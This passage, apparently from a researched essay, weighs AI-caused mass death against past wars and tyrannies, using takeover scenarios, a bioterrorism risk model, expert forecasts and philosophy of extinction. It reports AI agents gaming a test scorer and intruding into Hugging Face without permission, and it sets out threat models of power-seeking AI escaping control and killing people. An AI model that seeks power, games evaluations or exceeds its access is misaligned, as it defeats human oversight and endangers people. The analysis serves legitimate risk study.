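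The first of Critch and Tsimerman's stories conflicts with RAND's conclusion that extinction by any of its three methods would require an actor who intentionally sought it. Nobody in the story wants people dead, but people lose their economic value, then their political influence, and finally their food. Still, machines deliberately kill some people, since they treat violent protesters as pests. The story also assumes that billions of people fail to protect their farmland while they still can.

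Critch and Tsimerman present the stories as possibilities and give no probabilities. Four of the five depend on large numbers of capable robots or drones, and in two of those four, humanoid robots are commonplace or do almost any human job from 2027. If robots take decades longer, the events in those four stories would be delayed too. The story about individuals depends less on hardware, but it skips the practical details by assuming that perfect rehearsal in a simulation solves every problem that real attackers have run into.

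The story about AI as the perpetrator follows the order that the Observatory proposed. The AI first takes control, and its surviving subjects lead pleasant lives. It kills them only after its robots have built an economy that needs no human workers, which gives it the one capability that no past killer had.

### The argument for a new kind of perpetrator

Several authors argue that an AI acting on its own could do worse than any human. Their arguments differ in detail but usually have five premises. First, companies build systems much more capable than people. Second, some of these systems have aims that nobody intended. Third, these systems seek power because it would help them achieve those aims. Fourth, people try to stop them and fail. Fifth, the systems have no sufficient reason to keep people alive.

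The first premise is about ability. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, use chess to explain why they expect humans to lose to such a system. A person playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the winning moves. This makes it reasonable to fear an opponent whose methods we can't foresee. But a chess program starts with the same pieces as its opponent and can practise the exact game millions of times, whereas an AI would start with hardly any physical resources and could simulate the world only roughly.

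The unintended aims would come from training. Developers reward behaviour that scores well rather than writing an AI's aims into its code, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a system can learn to pursue the score instead of what the developers wanted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who doubt that attempts to give AI human values will save humanity, also argue that AI systems will form goals that conflict with ours. The agents of July 2026 gave a small example of unintended aims when they tried to fool the scorer of their test. But wanting to pass a test is very different from having a lasting aim for which an AI would go to war with humanity.

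Power is useful for many goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman's earlier suggestion that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing an unrelated goal, since most goals could use resources that people now use. This reasoning is most convincing for open-ended goals, such as making as much of something as possible. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday would gain much less from taking power. Hendrycks and colleagues add that an AI might not need to seize power, because companies and armies could hand it over to keep up with their rivals.

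The fourth premise, that people would fail to stop such systems, is the hardest to assess. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity may get only one try. Developers can test a system too weak to take over, but the results may not hold for one strong enough to do so, and by then a mistake could be fatal. If they are right, even many successful tests would provide limited reassurance. Their argument assumes that a system would go from harmless to unstoppable before anyone noticed and reacted, and that other AI systems would not help people resist it.

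The last premise matters most for the comparison with human violence. An AI with its own robots would not need the taxes, labour or obedience that most past perpetrators wanted from survivors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that human bodies are made of useful resources and that people depend on many more, such as land and energy. People might also be dangerous to the AI because they could switch it off or build a rival.

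However, an AI that doesn't need people might still have no reason to kill all of them. Keeping some humans alive might take few of a very powerful AI's resources, so even a weak preference for human survival could save them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would reliably produce such a preference. The premise is therefore partly a claim about motives that nobody has been able to observe.

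Because the argument needs all five premises, modest differences in confidence in each one lead to large differences in confidence in the conclusion. In an invented example, someone who gives each premise a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 77% for the conclusion. At 80% each the result is 33%, and at 50% it is 3%. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of the conclusion. But a worst case only has to be plausible, so a reader who gives the conclusion a 3% chance might still accept that an AI could do more harm than any human has.

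Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against such accounts. The objection is fairer for some premises than for others. Researchers can test whether present systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and the results could raise or lower confidence that stronger systems would do so, but nobody can safely test whether humanity would lose to a stronger system. The three critics have a stake in the answer, since they published the essay through their own company, Mechanize, and open it by noting that others say their work endangers the world.

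### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread and remained under human control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing. But they think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can prevent capable systems from getting much of it.

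One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that people will have AI too. A chess player can't make a chess program play better by helping it, but they think few real tasks depend as heavily on speed and calculation as chess does. If they are right, an AI would face people who have both AI tools and most of the world's physical resources.

They also argue that an AI has to earn trust. If a shop owner sent a robot to get paperclips "as quickly as possible", it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and the owner would shut it down before it ever got to run a factory. A deceptive system could behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to help detect deception.

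The argument about trust is strongest for systems that use only the access people give them. In July 2026, the agents got into Hugging Face without permission, before any customer had decided whether to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the intrusion ended within days and that ordinary security improvements would make the next one harder, but that would defend security measures rather than gradual adoption.

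Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions bear on an AI's ability to outthink its opponents and recruit human helpers. *AI is not normal technology*, one of several replies, describes both as already false or about to become so. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give up £20 for charity, because people often donate anyway. A fair test would have to get people to do something that really harmed them, which no ethics board is likely to allow.

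Their essay describes the median outcome, the middle of the range they consider possible, and excludes military AI. A person could therefore agree with all of it and still think that AI has a 5% chance of killing billions, or that its main danger is in war.

They do discuss extreme outcomes when they call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later measurements resolved the uncertainty, but astronomers took the 2% seriously until then, and no comparable observation is available for AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that such risks form a separate category and that they should get lower priority.

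The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about jobs, but he considered AI's dangers abnormal because AI keeps gaining abilities that even its developers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that they had made two separate arguments. The first is that AI will change the economy gradually because adoption is slow. The second, about misuse, depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares.

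They acknowledged in the same reply that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A rogue AI wouldn't have to wait either. Their case against a takeover therefore has to rest mainly on defences such as secure infrastructure, monitoring and limits on what each system can access, which are also useful against human attackers. RAND and the Observatory disagree about whether such defences would hold against a much more capable opponent, and neither has experimental evidence that answers the question.

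In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to change their view of AI because one product, GPT-5, disappointed them. One incident shouldn't change it either, but repeated unauthorised attacks by AI agents would be stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than a good or bad product launch.

### Deaths short of extinction

RAND's study would not count a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity as causing extinction, although it would kill almost 8 billion people, about 110 times the middle estimate for the Second World War. The 800 million deaths needed for an event to count as a catastrophe would be 11 times that war's toll. Vermeer says his team did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. Their finding that extinction would be very hard to cause therefore does not show whether AI could kill more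 people than human violence has.

Killing billions would also require less than killing everyone. An attacker would not have to reach isolated communities, an AI would not have to keep operating without people, and nobody would have to want extinction. Vermeer's team found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but a false warning or an automated response could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. In the Observatory's reading of the RAND report, deceiving leaders or taking control of weapons without authorisation would pose a serious risk of nuclear use.

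People can already start such a war without AI, and it would leave perhaps a billion survivors. An AI perpetrator might therefore add only outcomes worse than that, up to the death of everyone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human control. Collapse and extinction could look much alike in the first few years, with most people dead and the survivors scattered. The outcome would then depend on whether anyone was still hunting the survivors. After a nuclear war between states, the armies would have little reason to search remote islands for them, and after a few years would probably lack the fuel. An AI that could run its own factories might still have fuel and a reason to keep searching.

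## Risk models and expert forecasts

Researchers have tried two ways of estimating the probabilities that scenarios leave out. In a risk model, they split a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. In a forecast, they ask people to estimate the probability of the whole event. Both methods depend heavily on judgement, because there are hardly any past cases to count.

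### From a test result to expected deaths

The method that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies to biological weapons starts with a scenario and a model of its steps, before any estimate of the baseline risk or the uplift. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through one such scenario in detail. Luca Righetti is a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies how to govern AI. His attackers work alone or in groups of up to five and try to start an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. This leaves out states, anthrax and organisations such as Aum Shinrikyo, so the model covers only part of the biological risk. Its formula is

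expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The table gives Righetti's values for the first four inputs, and the last row is their product. The value after an arrow applies if AI passes two tests. It passes the first if, in a randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. It passes the second if graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory.

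| | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

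For the biologists without AI, the calculation is 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.006 releases a year. The total for all three groups is about 0.008 a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and each epidemic an average toll of 2.5 million deaths. On these figures, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%, and expected deaths from about 4,000 to 28,000 a year.

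The latest version of Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI raises the risk from 0.15% to 1.0% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000, an increase of 12,000. GovAI's web summary of the report gives lower figures, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. The tables in the full report also mislabel the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, since the totals are about right only if it is the share who get through. That row's value for the two less specialised groups is 26% in most tables and 33% in the summary table.

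His death figures are lower than the simple product because he drew each input at random from a range, 100,000 times, and reported the median result. Expected deaths are the mean, which is higher because a few combinations of inputs produce enormous tolls. If the results are spread as evenly on a logarithmic scale as his ranges suggest, the mean is about four times the median, and AI would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, not 12,000. For comparison, one of the extrapolations from past wars implies at least 250,000 expected deaths a year from wars that kill over a billion people.

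None of these numbers describes an existing AI system. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no evidence that mid-2025 models would pass the first test. Righetti also assumes that nobody adds new safeguards, because he wants to show how valuable they would be.

### The assumption that matters most

Changing the inputs one or two at a time shows where the increase comes from.

| Change to the baseline | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
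|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| More graduates and other people willing to try | 0.20% |
| Graduates more successful in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| All three groups more successful in the laboratory | 0.69% |
| All of the changes together | 1.1% |

Doubling the willingness of graduates and other people adds very little while few of them have the skill, but it adds almost half of the total increase once AI has given the skill to many more of them. Righetti doubles willingness because more people might try if they knew AI made success more likely. That is plausible, but an uplift trial can't test it.

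Willingness is also among the least certain inputs. The superforecasters who reviewed the model, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, put the figure for graduates between 0.01 and 1 per million. With every other input at its AI value, moving from the low end of that range to the high end raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.6% to more than 10%. Even if a laboratory trial measured skill perfectly, the estimated chance would still be uncertain by a factor of nearly 20.

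A very rough comparison with the historical record suggests that the willingness figures in Righetti's baseline may be too high. If people who would fail are as willing to try as those who would succeed, his numbers imply between two and three serious attempts a year worldwide, or more than 100 in 40 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cited only 42 bioterrorism incidents of any kind between 1972 and 2014. However, the number of people with the money and education to try has grown since then.

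Some attempts may also have ended before anyone noticed them. Righetti estimates, from studies of past plots and a survey of forecasters, that only 32% of attackers who put in a month of effort would keep going for three months, and 8% for a year. An AI that helps only very persistent people would therefore help few attackers. To raise the overall success rate much, an AI would have to help novices finish the work before they gave up.

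The average number of deaths per epidemic depends mainly on rare, very large epidemics. Most of the estimates Righetti collected from the record of natural epidemics are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. He chose 2.5 million, and a reader who doubts that an amateur could cause one of the very largest epidemics would choose a lower number.

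In the model's first scenario, AI makes epidemics more frequent but no deadlier. In the second, AI or another technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus, so Righetti raises the average toll to 10 million deaths per epidemic, with a plausible upper limit of 100 million. Expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. An epidemic at the upper limit would kill more people than the middle estimate for the Second World War, but only an eighth of the 800 million needed to count as a catastrophe. The model is therefore much more useful for estimating the risk AI adds than for estimating its worst case.

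Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. In their median estimates for the first scenario, the annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Their agreement with Righetti is less reassuring because they had read his reasoning and numbers first, and some of their individual ranges did not overlap. The specialists' median for expected deaths rose much less than his, from 5,000 to 7,000, mainly because they expected AI to give fewer people the necessary skill.

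*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes measuring expected casualties per incident instead. A score for a single attack doesn't depend on how willing people are to carry one out, but converting it to deaths per year requires an estimate of how many attacks there will be.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. They directly estimated the overall probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median specialist gave 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

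Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The scenario was therefore more or less already real when the specialists described it as hypothetical.

A model's own test score doesn't measure uplift, so it doesn't show that the risk had just become five times as high. The specialists' answers to another question suggest that they gave the score too much weight. They put the risk slightly lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, though that would be a far more dangerous development than a good test score.

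The specialists also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, about nine tenths on their figures. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, they lowered their estimate of the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law made sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. The reduction depends on keeping the most capable models closed, because anyone who can download and modify a model can also remove its restrictions.

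The laboratory trial let the Institute check forecasts against a real result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict that result.

| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
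| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, though there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could partly be chance.

Before seeing the result, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The definition was slightly broader than in the earlier study because it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. It covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. After seeing the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

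The change is modest for people who had expected AI to more than double the success rate. It makes sense if they thought novices with chatbots were only a small part of the danger. They also said that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift, from 5% to 25%, would raise their estimate only to 0.7%. Accidents and skilled attackers would still contribute to the risk, and beginners would still face the other steps that stop them.

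The starting figure of 0.3% is harder to explain. By the time of this survey, AI had already met the condition under which the earlier specialists had predicted 1.5%. The two groups were different, but either the later forecasters gave the virology test much less weight, or many of them had not taken into account that AI had met the condition.

### AI beside other causes

Forecasters have to answer the same question about AI, nuclear war and disease to compare them. The Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts do this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They wrote forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers used the 10% threshold for a catastrophe and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The table shows the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100, as Hadshar reported them.

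| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| All causes, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, but they thought AI was five times as likely to kill everyone. Dividing their extinction forecasts by their catastrophe forecasts gives an AI catastrophe roughly an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with about 2% for a nuclear catastrophe.

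The tournament's AI experts were much more worried, with median forecasts of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the biology experts' median forecast for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was 3%, though only seven of them answered that survey.

The experts' knowledge may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in who took part. The organisers recruited experts partly through groups that study threats to humanity's existence. According to readers' comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject.

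Newer forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up to answer questions every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, its members considered a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.

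| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

This looks like a large shift from the superforecasters of 2022, for whom AI made up less than a quarter of the total, but it is hardly a shift from the experts of that year. The median domain expert then put the total at 20%, and the AI experts' 12% for AI is about 60% of that. Their 12% was slightly higher than the 10% that the 2026 panel gave for rapid progress. The two groups were recruited differently, so this is weak evidence that expert opinion has stayed the same, and even weaker evidence that experts have become more alarmed. The 2026 summary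 compares AI with all causes together, so it doesn't update the separate figures for nuclear war and disease.

Forecasters considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. So superforecasters do not generally dismiss the risks of AI. But many forecasters doubt that harm would reach 10% of humanity, and some expect accidents to lead to protective rules before it does.

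*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

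These numbers aren't comparable with the panel's 0.08% to 1% for 2030, because they are based on a different definition of *catastrophe*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the panel's threshold, and a cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in losses would count even if it killed no one.

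### Counting the same disaster twice

An AI-aided pandemic could count as a disaster caused by AI, by an engineered pathogen or by a terrorist. In the 2022 tournament, people who thought AI might cause a catastrophe mentioned biological and nuclear weapons as possible means. Williams also points out that some questions about biological weapons might not cover a pathogen that an AI released by itself, because the release might not count as the work of a state or a non-state group.

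Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an engineered pandemic this century would be 2% without AI and is 3% with it, and that AI helps the attackers in half of the cases where a pandemic occurs. A survey could correctly report 3% for engineered pathogens and 1.5% for disasters involving AI. Adding these figures gives 4.5%, which overstates the 3% chance of a pandemic because it counts the AI-assisted ones twice. The marginal risk from AI is the increase from 2% to 3%, or one percentage point, which is less than the survey's 1.5% figure.

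Experts on the 2026 panel who attributed most of the total risk to AI argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers as separate from AI. Two people could therefore expect the same wars and pandemics but attribute very different shares of the risk to AI.

Comparing total risk in the two futures avoids the problem, because it doesn't require assigning each disaster to a cause. If AI accounts for 2 percentage points of risk in the slow future, and that is 30% of the total, then the total is about 7%, compared with 15% in the rapid future. Rapid progress would then add about 8 points. This calculation is rough, since medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other. It also measures the risk that faster progress adds to a world that already has AI.

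### How far to trust the numbers

Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they can check each forecast the next day. No one can learn this way from forecasts for 2100, and even forecasts of the annual chance of an epidemic are almost impossible to check. If one forecaster puts that chance at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, it would take about 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by twenty to one.

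The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and people who were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about the long term. So there is little reason so far to prefer the superforecasters' 2.13% to the AI experts' 12%, although researchers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. There is some reason to prefer a group's median to one person's opinion, because taking the median of everyone's forecasts made them considerably more accurate. Even the median, however, was no more accurate than a simple continuation of existing trends.

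Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters had given the eventual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Forecasting deaths from AI requires estimating both how capable AI will become and how far that capability will change what people can do. Because forecasters were too low on the first and too high on the second, their errors don't show that all their estimates of AI risk are too low.

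The wording of a question can matter more than either. When the Institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Someone who means only "possible but very unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and one in 100,000 when asked for odds. An Institute employee thought the effect would be smaller among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to small probabilities, but nobody had tested that in the tournament.

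Forecasters who discussed their reasons at length still disagreed. Few people in the tournament changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Those who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for disease and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may come from different general views of how fragile the world is. In a later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people from opposing camps worked together to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

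If AI progressed faster than the sceptics expected, that kind of gap would only partly close. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI could do any human job by 2070. Superforecasters then raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts still thought extinction six times as likely.

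## Whether extinction or permanent tyranny can be ranked against past atrocities

Forecasters who agree on every probability could still disagree about how bad each outcome would be. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, and philosophers disagree about whether those deaths would be most of the loss or a tiny part of it. Tyranny is also hard to rank, because a regime can enslave people for generations without killing most of them.

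### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

If only deaths count, most people are right. At today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. Killing the survivors too would add only slightly more deaths than the Second World War caused.

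But the survivors could rebuild. Parfit points out that civilisation is a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. A steady population of 8 billion, with each person living to 80, needs about 100 million births a year. Over a million years, that is 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the number of people alive now. Rendall, writing on the badness of extinction, quotes an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse" than the war that leaves survivors.

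Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. The first group, classical utilitarians, judges outcomes by the total amount of happiness. One of them, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, thought that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The second group cares less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these areas may still be to come.

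The cause of extinction might matter to people in the second group, because machines that outlived humanity might be able to continue its science. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we ought to prevent extinction often depends on what we value about humans. *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues more narrowly against giving humanity's existence a value of its own, on top of the welfare of the people in it.

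On Parfit's view, extinction is far worse than any past atrocity, because each of those left survivors who could carry on. Killing the 800,000 survivors of RAND's hypothetical pandemic would add about as many deaths as the Rwandan genocide, but it would also destroy the whole human future. An AI's ability to hunt down the last survivors would then matter more than its ability to kill the first 7 billion people. The same reasoning affects safety spending. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found that reducing the risk of extinction could be more cost-effective than reducing smaller biological risks, especially if future lives count.

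### Whether people who are never born lose anything

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in 2017 that the people who would never be born don't give us a reason against extinction. She considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She then applied contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Someone who never exists can't reject anything, so she accepted only the two reasons about harm to existing people.

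Finneron-Burns's argument reverses Parfit's ranking. Going from 99% of people killed to 100% adds 80 million deaths and the survivors' suffering, which is far less harm than killing the first 99%. If everyone freely chose to have no children, the resulting extinction might, on her view, wrong nobody. But her argument is about when causing extinction wrongs people, so a reader could accept it and still think an empty world would be a terrible loss. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply that she and the philosopher Johann Frick rely on an assumption about the moral status of merely possible people.

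Parfit had earlier argued against views that consider only what is good or bad for particular people. Suppose a community chooses a risky source of energy, which raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a disaster that kills thousands. The choice changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have been born under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for none of them, yet something is clearly wrong with it. He concluded that morality needs a principle about the quality and number of lives, whoever lives them.

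This is convincing when some people will exist either way. It is less convincing about extinction, because a person could care how well future generations live, whoever they are, without thinking it bad if there are none. Another problem is that simply adding up happiness implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. He admitted that he had not found a theory that avoided this conclusion and also solved the other problems he had raised.

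### How long the future would last

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, questions how large humanity's future will be rather than how much it matters morally. People who worry about extinction often think the risk is high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions estimates of one in six and nearly one in five for this century. If later centuries are as dangerous, surviving this one probably won't give humanity a long future.

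In a simple model where the chance of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries. The table assumes 10 billion births a century.

| Chance of extinction per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 billion |
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 100 trillion |

At a risk of 20% per century, the loss of the future is about five times as large as the 7.92 billion deaths in the 99% war. Parfit's ranking still holds if the survivors would soon rebuild, but the gap is far smaller than a million to one. The ranking reverses only if the risk is above about 56%.

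Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value. In this model, removing all of one century's risk adds only one expected century of survival, whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The gain is much larger if humanity is living through what Thorstad calls a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk soon. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, removing this century's risk adds 2,000 expected centuries. He argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak, and concludes that preventing extinction may be valuable but perhaps not astronomically so. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common errors lowers the estimated value further.

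All these sums assume that the future would be good. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the case for preventing extinction depends largely on whether the future would be good, and how good.

### Harms that leave people alive

Death counts leave out most of the harm done by slavery. According to estimates in the Slave Voyages database, slave traders put about 12.5 million Africans on ships across the Atlantic, and 10.7 million survived the crossing. A count of deaths at sea would include the other 1.8 million and omit everyone who lived on in slavery. Death tolls also omit people who survive torture and most of the million or more people whom China interned in Xinjiang.

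Terror also affects people whom the police never arrest. Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, writes that the governments of countries such as Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and that its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants, which required threats that everybody believed. A ruler served by machines would have less need for human servants, and so perhaps less reason to terrorise people, but also less reason to keep them alive.

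Ranking tyranny against killing requires deciding how much lost life is as bad as a year under tyranny. Suppose a regime ruled 8 billion people for 1,000 years, or 8 trillion years of human life. If each victim of the Second World War lost 40 years, the war took about 2.9 billion years of life. The tyranny would be as bad as the war if each year a person lived under it were as bad as losing about three hours of life. At 15 days per year, it would be as bad as killing everyone alive today, leaving aside the loss of future generations. There is no agreed rate, but people have often risked death to escape tyrannies, so three hours seems far too low.

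### Why tyrannies have ended

No totalitarian regime has lasted close to 1,000 years. In extracts from his chapter, published on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before its enemies defeated it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed its rule after Mao's death.

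Caplan sees succession as the crucial problem. A regime needs new leaders who are as committed as the old ones, but it also has to keep up with freer rivals, which exposes future leaders to ideas that weaken their commitment. In a 2010 Econlib post, he blames the Soviet collapse on leaders like Gorbachev, who weren't ruthless enough to keep power. *Stable totalitarianism* lists similar causes for the end of such regimes: external forces, internal resistance and a gradual change in values.

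| What ended or softened past tyrannies | How AI might weaken it | What could still limit the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies | A large lead in AI might let one state conquer its rivals | Rivals may have comparable AI |
| Less committed successors | Lie detection could screen candidates, or AI could go on enforcing a dead founder's rules | The AI would have to stay loyal for centuries |
| Knowledge of life in freer countries | Automated censorship could hide it | Rulers must still learn from their rivals |
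| Resistance at home | Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace informers and soldiers | Encrypted messages and other tools also help rebels |

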